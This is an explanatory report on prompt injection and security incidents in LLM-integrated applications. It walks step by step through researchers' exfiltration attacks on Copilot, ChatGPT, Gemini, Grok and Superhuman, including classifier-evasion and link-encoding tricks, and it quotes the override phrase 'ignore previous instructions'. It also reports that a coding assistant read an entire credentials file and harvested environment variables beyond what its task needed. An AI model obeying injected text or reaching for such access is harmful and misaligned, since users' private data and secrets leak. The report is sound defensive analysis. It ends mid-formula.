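# Publicly reported security incidents in applications built on language models, and how they are disclosed

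## How applications built on language models work and how they are attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that extends a given text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small unit of text. An LLM-integrated application passes text to an LLM and uses the output to answer users or to act. Familiar examples are support chatbots, email assistants and coding tools. An application is an agent if its model chooses actions, such as sending email or running code, and carries them out through tools.

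Researchers have been publishing security flaws in applications built on language models since 2022. Some of the security problems in these applications come from the language model and have little precedent in older software. Much of the rest is common to all online services, including bugs, stolen passwords and breaches at suppliers. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of what happens between a user's question and the application's answer.

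### One request through an email assistant

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant for a public hacking contest, which they describe in *LLMail-Inject*. The assistant has roughly the same parts as a commercial product. An office worker might ask it, for example, about the second-quarter budget.

1. The developer has already written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language about what the assistant is for and which tools it has.
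2. The worker types the question.
3. A retriever, which is a search program, looks through the mailbox and returns the ten most relevant emails.
4. The application joins the developer's instructions, the question and the ten emails into one long text and passes it to the model.
5. The model produces more text. If this is an ordinary answer, the application displays it. If it has the form of a tool call (the name of the email tool, a recipient, a message), conventional software reads the call and sends the email.
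6. Where a tool returns a result, the application adds that to the text too, and the model runs again.

Anyone can send an email, so anyone can place text in the input of an assistant that reads a user's mail. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and has no password, no access to the victim's device and no control over the system prompt. What such an attacker can achieve depends on the permissions the user has given the assistant, and an assistant that can send and delete emails is a much more valuable target than one that can only search and summarise them.

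In the hardest level of the contest, the attacker's email had to appear in the search results, get past the defences and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from a different email. Across all levels, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025, using 208,095 distinct texts. About 29,000 of those texts triggered the email tool, but only about 3,000, or roughly 1.4% of the distinct texts, also evaded the defences. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for real products. Unlike real attackers, the contestants knew which defences they faced and could retry freely with feedback. However, they also had to beat defences that many products may lack, and the two models were modest even for the time.

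### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection is an older attack that also exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text. Many websites look things up in a database by writing a command in a language called SQL and pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, and perhaps delete a table.

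Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the name "prompt injection" from it. Simon Willison is a software developer, and on 12 September 2022 he was writing about examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. (Goodside may not have been first: Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, thinks that a company called Preamble probably found the problem earlier and kept quiet about it.)

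Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately. The database fills the placeholder with the input but never interprets it as a command, whatever it contains. In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

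The cure for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, because a database distinguishes commands from values and a language model does not. In a model, "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He wrote the piece because he kept meeting experienced security people who expected the SQL cure to carry over. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit the damage.

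Applications wrap each part of the text in role tags that mark it as the system prompt, the user's message, tool output and so on. Vendors train their models to give the system prompt the most authority and tool output none. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine how a model represents text internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with a small open model. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words,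 so the style of the text had more influence than its tags.

This confusion predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. That result is only a correlation, but in a separate test, Ye and colleagues reworded injected text to keep its argument without imitating the model's style. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the attacks succeeded mainly because of the style.

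Newer models are much harder to attack. Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from a test assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the company's three latest models. In OpenAI's tests, as described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher share of those arriving through tools and outside content.

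Zero successes in 720 tries is somewhat reassuring. But even if every try was independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 240, and it covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work largely by memorising known attacks, and they point to human testers who reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The newest models therefore have a strong tendency to keep instructions and data separate, but nobody has found a way to guarantee that they will.

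### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types this text into the application. Three days after Willison coined the term "prompt injection", a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to post its own instructions and threats to overthrow the president.

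In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the application will later read for another user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They listed several places where an attacker could leave the instructions, including web pages, code repositories and emails. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible words in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview. Even a plain text file can carry the instructions, as Microsoft (2025) points out in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*.

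Indirect prompt injection is a more serious security problem than the direct form because it harms a user who only asked for a summary. It has also become harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with action items, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. A filter looking for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have missed it. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

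Jailbreaking is the attempt to get a model to ignore its own safety rules, usually by a user who wants content that the vendor forbids. Willison has complained for years that people confuse it with prompt injection, including in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). He worries that developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to provide a recipe for napalm will dismiss it as the model vendor's embarrassment, when their own users could have their email stolen.

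Others define prompt injection differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it more narrowly, as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. That excludes most direct prompt injection. Counts of "prompt injection incidents" can therefore differ widely just because they use different definitions.

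### The lethal trifecta and how data gets out

An injected instruction does little harm in an application that has nothing to steal and no way to act. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three features that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The budget assistant has all three, since it reads the worker's mailbox, strangers can send messages to that mailbox, and it can send email.

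Exfiltration is sending private data to someone who should not have it. An attacker can do this without an email tool, because a web address can carry extra text to the server, and servers commonly log every address that visitors request. If an injection gets the model to write an address on the attacker's server with private data attached, any request for that address delivers the data. The user has to click a link to request its address, but the browser requests an image's address automatically to display the answer. Loading images is therefore one way to make an attack what security researchers call zero-click, meaning that it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product.

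Vendors have mostly responded by blocking the routes through which data can leak. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked the technique. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence because it holds even if the injection succeeds, whereas a probabilistic defence only lowers the odds. Vendors fixed almost all the cases Willison had collected by mid-2025 in this way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more general rule. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise it tries another source or warns the user. A list of trusted sites would be weaker, since many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

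Routes by which data can leave an application are easy to miss. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links, using a website whose nested links let Claude spell out the user's name one letter at a time. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

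Some attacks don't need a way to send data to the attacker. Microsoft's examples include an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's real address, and an agent that runs an attacker's commands with the user's permissions.

### Three routes to harm

Applications can also expose data without anyone manipulating the model. The software around the model is ordinary software, with logins, databases and temporary stores of recent data, and a fault in it can show one customer's conversations to another even without an attack. The application also holds credentials (passwords and access tokens) for the mailboxes and other services it connects to. An attacker who steals these, or who compromises a supplier of the application's code or tools, can reach the data directly.

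Security bodies classify supply-chain attacks separately from injection. Vassilev gave supply-chain attacks their own entry when presenting the 2025 edition of the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. In a developer post, Microsoft (2025) describes a tool that changes after the user has approved it and begins to leak data. Microsoft recommends controls on suppliers as well as filters for injected text.

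Some incidents are hard to classify. In August 2026 Rehberger showed an attack in which Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. He said the attack worked 80% of the time. Willison first classified it as prompt injection, but a reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". The classification still matters because the remedies differ. Patching a bug or cancelling a stolen password fixes that particular problem, but after a prompt injection a company can only block one route for data to leave and make the next attempt less likely to work.

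### The vocabulary of disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a system's security, whether or not anyone has. Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an action the user did not intend. A CVE is a public identifier for a single vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures numbering scheme. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is Microsoft's identifier for an injection that arrived by email. A CVE often comes with a CVSS score, which rates the vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

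In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. After finding the email flaw just mentioned, known as EchoLeak, Aim Labs followed this process and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025). A bug bounty is a vendor's program for paying outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI's program covers new injection paths and risks of data exposure. Payment is at the vendor's discretion, and Anthropic paid Paul nothing for his chain of links because, it said, it had already found the flaw itself.

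## What counts as a security incident

News reports often put very different events side by side. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote about critical flaws in AI coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google that left the tools open to prompt injection. In the next sentence, it reported that CrowdStrike, a security company, had seen several groups of attackers use a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to obtain credentials and install malware. People might call all of these security incidents, but only the Langflow report describes attackers using a flaw. That flaw was also an ordinary code injection that needed no login, not a prompt injection. Anyone who wants to count incidents, or to argue from how few there are, has to keep such reports apart.

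### Five kinds of report

| Kind | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Someone has found a flaw that an attacker could use. | A description that the vendor confirms or others can reproduce, with a stated effect on security |
| Demonstration | Researchers have carried out a working attack on their own accounts or test systems. | A record of the attack working from start to finish, and of whose systems it touched |
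| Attempted attack | An attacker has tried to exploit a target that did not agree to it, and has failed or hit a decoy. | The attacker's text or code, and signs that the attacker wanted it to succeed |
| Exploitation in the wild | An attacker has made a vulnerability work against people or organisations that did not agree to it. | Logs, stolen material or a credible confirmation that the attack worked |
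| Breach with identified harm | Someone has accessed, altered or taken data or systems without authorisation, and the loss has a known victim. | Whose data or system it was, what happened to it and what that cost them |

Getting a model to misbehave does not always reveal a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the organisations that assign CVEs, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, and the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique usually should not either. Most filters for injected text seem to fit that description, so getting a sentence past one is probably not a vulnerability in itself, though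 a resulting data leak may be.

A demonstration is stronger evidence than a description of a flaw because it shows the whole attack working, but it is not evidence that anyone has used the attack on a victim. The email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues is a research demonstration, since the organisers built the target for people to attack. So is the work on EchoLeak, the Microsoft email flaw.

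The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, has published the most careful test for attacks on targets that have not agreed to them. For a vulnerability to qualify, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept (code that shows how an attack would work) do not. If an attacker's code runs successfully on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to observe attacks, CISA classes it as an attempt because the attacker gets no real information.

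Combining attempts and successes makes sense for an agency deciding what people should patch first, but is less useful for working out how much damage attackers have done. The wording also fits prompt injection poorly, because an injected email may be a few sentences of ordinary English, and it is debatable whether a model that follows them has run malicious code. Intent is difficult to judge too, since hidden instructions on a web page could be an attack, a researcher's test or a joke.

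Verizon, the telecoms company, also distinguishes incidents from breaches in its annual study of data breaches. An incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, while a breach requires confirmed disclosure. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, most of which presumably had nothing to do with AI. Counting incidents instead of breaches therefore gives a total about 80% higher.

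An ordinary software fault can cause a breach without an attacker, so a case can reach the last row of the table without passing through the others. Other cases probably stay too high in the table because there is too little evidence to move them down. Verizon (2026) says its researchers often lack the specific details of an incident, partly because of a "culture of secrecy".

The same flaw can also appear in several rows. A researcher tested a prompt injection on a copy of the code repository of Cline, a coding agent. An unknown person then reportedly used a prompt injection against the real repository to publish an unauthorised version of the product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records this as one incident with five reports, and notes that Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed.

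### Security definitions and AI definitions

Published definitions of an incident come from two traditions. Security definitions are mainly about information and rules, and AI definitions are mainly about harm.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard security definition of an incident, which comes from a US statute. An event is anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority. A violation, or imminent threat of violation, of the law or of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies also counts. All seven examples in the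 paper involve an attacker, but an employee who breaks the acceptable use policy also meets the definition.

NIST, the agency that published this guidance, also lists in its glossary a version of the definition from another of its publications, with "potentially" in place of "imminently". Under that version, an unpatched vulnerability in an email assistant is arguably an incident before anyone has attacked it.

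The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four types of harm:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
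- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" such harm but has not done so. A demonstration is therefore at most a hazard.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses a slightly broader definition because it includes near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the guide suggests asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. It classifies anything that describes a danger but no qualifying event as an "issue", and it excludes proof-of-concept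 security demonstrations by default.

Their definition of near harm is narrow because something outside the system has to prevent the damage. A case counts if a bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer who has cloned someone's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. By the same logic, an injected email that an assistant's own filter blocks would not usually count, which would exclude a large share of attempted attacks. However, the database records public allegations of harm without requiring proof or determining whether each one is true.

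The security and AI definitions therefore only partly overlap. A fake video of a political candidate can count as an incident under Atherton and McGregor's definition even if no one's computer was at risk. If poor access controls expose employees' data in a company's AI program, that is clearly a security incident, but Atherton and McGregor would leave it out because the AI did not cause the exposure.

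### Samsung, 2023

In spring 2023, the South Korean press reported that Samsung employees had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it. There was no attacker, but the employees probably broke a security rule, since Samsung had reportedly warned staff not to enter sensitive information. Samsung itself was harmed because it lost control of the code to an outside company, though there is no public evidence that a competitor obtained it.

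The employees disclosed the code by pasting it into a chatbot, and nothing the language model wrote caused the disclosure. Pasting the code into an online translation service would have disclosed it just as effectively. The causation test is harder to apply than this comparison suggests, because the employees probably would not have pasted the code anywhere without a chatbot to help them with it.

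This is best described as a breach by insiders. It is mild, since the only identified harm is the loss of confidentiality. It is an incident under Nelson and colleagues' definition if the employees broke company policy. Under the OECD's definition, it looks more like a hazard, unless losing control of trade secrets counts as harm to property. Similar leaks are probably common. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts employees' use of unapproved AI at 45%, three times the previous level, and links it to a sharp rise in data leakage.

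### The one-dollar car, 2023

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California told the site's ChatGPT-based chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a large new SUV, and the chatbot accepted.

This was a direct prompt injection, and it worked because the model followed the injected instructions. The user wanted a funny screenshot, so "attacker" may be the wrong word for him. He did not get the car, and he gained no access to anything because the chatbot could only produce text. The dealer suffered only some embarrassment. Under the CVE Program's rules, a flaw with no security impact is not a vulnerability. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong answer that no one relies on as an issue or a product error, but they also accept brief reputational injury as harm, so an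 editor could reasonably count this as an incident or not.

The dealer's chatbot case does not belong in any of the five rows. The dealer had not agreed to a test, so it was not a demonstration in the research sense, and no security was broken. If the chatbot had been able to issue valid contracts, the same conversation could have been a serious attack. The Twitter bot that strangers manipulated into posting threats in 2022 is a trivial example of exploitation in the wild, because they took partial control of what it published from the company's account.

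### Ten sessions with the production passwords

The hardest of the three cases comes from NordLayer, a security company. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file contained passwords for live systems and credentials for a human resources system and a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (stored settings that often include passwords) and exposed more credentials.

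Again, there was no attacker. Most companies would forbid sending production passwords to an outside service, but TechRadar does not identify a rule that was broken. (The same article describes a much clearer violation, in which an employee used an assistant to get around a company restriction on internal documents.) The harm is also uncertain. The company had good reason to replace its passwords, but there is no report of anyone misusing them.

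The model contributed more here than in the Samsung case. A conventional script would have read only the token it needed, whereas the assistant read everything and then searched more widely when the file was missing. But a person had decided to keep all those passwords in one file that the assistant could read. The only evidence comes from NordLayer, whose own monitoring product observed the session, and the article does not name the company involved.

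The number of incidents in this one case depends on the definition:

- CISA's test gives zero, because no attacker was involved.
- The OECD's gives zero incidents and one hazard, unless replacing the passwords counts as harm to property.
- Atherton and McGregor's gives one incident if replacing the passwords counts as harm, since the ten sessions form a single traceable episode. Otherwise it gives one issue.
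- The definition that Nelson and colleagues use plausibly gives one, or ten if each session is a separate occurrence.

Under Verizon's definitions, it would probably be an incident, but it would be a breach only if the AI service was not authorised to receive the passwords. The answer could therefore be anywhere from zero to ten, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The most sensible classification is a probable breach without an attacker, which would belong with the Samsung case if the affected company confirmed the details.

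### Why headlines about hacked AI often describe demonstrations

Researchers who make a commercial assistant leak their own data have attacked a real product. The headline "Researchers hack AI assistant" is therefore accurate, but it leaves out that the data was their own. Once another outlet shortens it to "AI assistant hacked", readers will assume there were victims.

Demonstrations, which harm no one, are also much easier for reporters to write about than real attacks. The researchers know every step of the attack, have screenshots and usually want publicity, while a company that has been attacked may not know exactly what happened and has reasons to keep quiet about the rest.

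Severity ratings can also confuse readers, because a vendor can rate a flaw "critical" before anyone has used it. CISA distinguishes how easily an attacker could use a flaw ("exploitable") from whether one has ("exploited"). It warns that a public proof of concept does not mean that anyone has used the flaw or will. But publication can make an attack more likely, so attackers may later use a flaw that had only been demonstrated when it was first reported. The quickest way to classify such a report is to find out whose account the data came from and whether the account's owner had agreed to the attack.

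## Prompt injections demonstrated by researchers

EchoLeak is the best documented attack of this kind. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a worker's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats before answering a question. Although only employees can question Copilot, an outsider can give it text to read by emailing one of them. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send private data out of the company without the worker clicking on anything. The flaw (CVE-2025-32711) has a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

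*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. The academic case study, *EchoLeak*, uses only public information and does not reproduce the attack. It explains clearly what happened, but the independent confirmation comes from Microsoft, which issued a fix and an advisory.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

The attacker's email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it, and Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the worker's question. A short email about one subject would rarely be retrieved, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and each containing the same instructions. Search systems often index long texts in pieces, so each section was another chance to match a question. Ravia writes that Copilot then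 retrieved the email when asked about various topics. He gives no retrieval rate, and Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked internally.

The email had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions before reaching the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good examples of real injections to train on. That may be part of the problem, but I don't think it's all of it, because many genuine work emails also ask people to find and compile information.

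The model then had the stranger's email and the company's private data in the same input. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the rest of that input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company directed the use of data from inside it, and he considers it the clearest warning sign in the attack. The email also included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, that the recipient never mention it. Copilot then left the email out of the sources for its answer, so the worker had no indication that an outside email was involved.

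Next, Aim Labs had to get the data out. Copilot could not send email, so they had it write a link to the attacker's server with the data in the address. Microsoft filtered outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, and Markdown allows several. The attack therefore worked if the worker clicked the link. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click.

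The remaining barrier was the content security policy of Copilot's web page, a list of the domains from which the browser may load content. The list excluded the attacker's server but included many of Microsoft's own services, so Aim Labs searched these for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a SharePoint service that did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and a Teams service that did so unconditionally. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, and the address in that second request contained the secret.

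Much of this chain relies on ordinary web security mistakes, such as a filter that misses an alternative notation and an approved domain that relays requests to unapproved ones. Microsoft could correct these on its own servers without solving prompt injection. *EchoLeak* includes a table of which defences would have stopped which step. It rates a strict policy on image domains as enough to prevent the zero-click leak, and labelling outside text in the model's input as not enough. These ratings are plausible, but they are the authors' reasoning. The paper describes them at one point as results of "our tests" and later states that the authors ran no experiments.

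The case study also calls EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to exfiltrate data from a production system. The attack worked on a real product but had no known victims. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim to a first is narrower and easier to defend: in earlier attacks, the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious document, or the attacker could extract only limited kinds of data.

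### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak used the email about a company restructuring that OpenAI later reproduced as an example of modern prompt injection. Its target was Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material for a report and can read a connected Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* is unusually open about how many attempts failed. (Radware is another security company.)

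Requests to send personal data to an outside address failed, even when presented as the user's own wish. The agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and learned that it had a tool for opening web addresses directly. Naming that tool in the email worked some of the time. Telling the agent to retry after failures worked more often, although it sometimes opened the address without attaching the data. Finally, they told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security. The model readily complied, and the software that made the request received only a meaningless string.

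ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers rather than through the worker's browser, as EchoLeak did, so an employer monitoring its own network and computers would not have seen it leave. The attacker could also choose more freely where to send the data. ChatGPT restricted the addresses from which it would display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

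OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as supplied. This blocked the method ShadowLeak had used, because ChatGPT could no longer add a name or home address to a link.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around the fix. The new email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit and told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the secret. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it complied with the rule against doing so. To keep the characters in order, the researchers supplied a separate set of 36 addresses for each position, or 720 for a string of 20 letters and digits. The method is cumbersome for stealing a whole mailbox but adequate for a password or a name. It is similar to the trick with nested links that Ayush Paul later used against Claude.

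Radware found a similar gap in the rules around ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but not from using memory first and then Gmail. The researchers wrote a file that, once a user shared it with ChatGPT, made ChatGPT save an instruction in memory to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message. ChatGPT then kept leaking data in new chats. In another test, they altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. They also described how the attack could spread if ChatGPT leaked addresses from the inbox and the attacker's server sent the same email to each one.

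OpenAI fixed these flaws in December 2025. Its stricter rule about addresses its crawler has already found seems to depend on attackers being unable to get a coded set of addresses into the crawler's index beforehand. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem is not solved.

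Each fix made theft slower or harder, but the two attacks are good evidence that OpenAI's first fix was too narrow. It banned one method of putting data into a web request. OpenAI needed to control whether a stranger's text could influence which requests ChatGPT made at all, because choosing among fixed addresses conveys information just as well as writing a new one.

Later summaries can present a demonstration as an actual breach, as happened with ZombieAgent. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred", but Radware's post reports only the company's own tests.

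### The same pattern in other products

Superhuman's email assistant had almost the same weakness as Copilot. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious email could make the assistant copy the contents of other messages into the address of an image when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The browser policy allowed requests to Google's document service, and Google Forms accepts submissions through a web address, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker's form.

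In the same month, the security company Varonis described an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot accepted a question in its web address, so a victim who clicked on a genuine Microsoft link submitted the attacker's text as if they had typed it. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so the researchers got past it by having Copilot repeat the action. The attacker's server could then send further instructions that were not in the original link.

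In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini by putting instructions in calendar invitations, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. The researchers got Gemini to leak data, delete calendar events, and operate lights and a boiler in a connected home. Some commands took effect only after the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks", which made the cause harder to spot.

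The most recent of these attacks targets Grok, xAI's chatbot. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page containing encrypted instructions, the key and a request to decrypt them. The encryption hides the instructions from filters that scan the page. When a user asks for a summary of the page, Grok runs code to decrypt the instructions, which then appear as the output of its own program. Adversa AI argues that the model is more likely to follow instructions in such output than the same instructions on a web page. The decrypted instructions make Grok open a web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation.

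Adversa AI has shown that the attack works, but not that it needs strong encryption. The company acknowledges that a weaker encoding might get past the same filters. Its headline refers to leaked "chat histories", while the text describes the prompts from the current conversation. The attack still worked on 19 August 2026, more than two months after Adversa AI reported it. A day or two later, Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026) reported no known real-world exploitation, no CVE and no setting users could change to protect themselves. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, a separate attack published the same week got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password.

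| Attack and product | Entry point | Data at risk | User action needed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Anything in Copilot's input, including retrieved emails, files and chats | Ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email | None; Microsoft found no affected customers |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Contents of the connected mailbox | Ask for research on the mailbox | None reported |
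| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Connected services, chats and stored memories | Ask about email, or share the file with ChatGPT | None reported |
| Reprompt, consumer Copilot | Link to Copilot | Personal data available to Copilot | Click the link | None reported |
| Calendar invitation, Gemini | Calendar event | Emails and calendar entries, plus control of connected devices | Ask about upcoming events | None reported |
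| Superhuman's assistant | Email | Contents of other emails | Ask for a summary of recent mail | None reported |
| Encrypted instructions, Grok | Web page | Name, location, subscription tier and prompts in the conversation | Ask for a summary of the page | None reported |

Researchers describe most of these attacks as zero-click, but the term covers quite different degrees of exposure. An attacker using EchoLeak could choose a victim, send an email and wait for the victim to work as usual. An attacker using the Grok flaw had to get the victim to ask about one particular web page, which is a normal request to make of a chatbot but much less certain to happen than a usual day's work.

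### Agent data injection

All the attacks described so far give the model new instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the user's task unchanged but falsifies the information the agent relies on to do it.

When an agent reads an email, its software passes the model a structured record with a sender, a subject and a body, separated by punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets. The mail service supplies the sender's address, so the agent has some reason to trust it, but a stranger can write the body. In agent data injection, the attacker fills the body with text that resembles the end of one record and the start of another, and the model treats part of the body as a second email from, say, a trusted colleague.

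In slightly simplified notation, let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model responds as if A had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection succeeds when the model responds as if A had been part of the trusted data:

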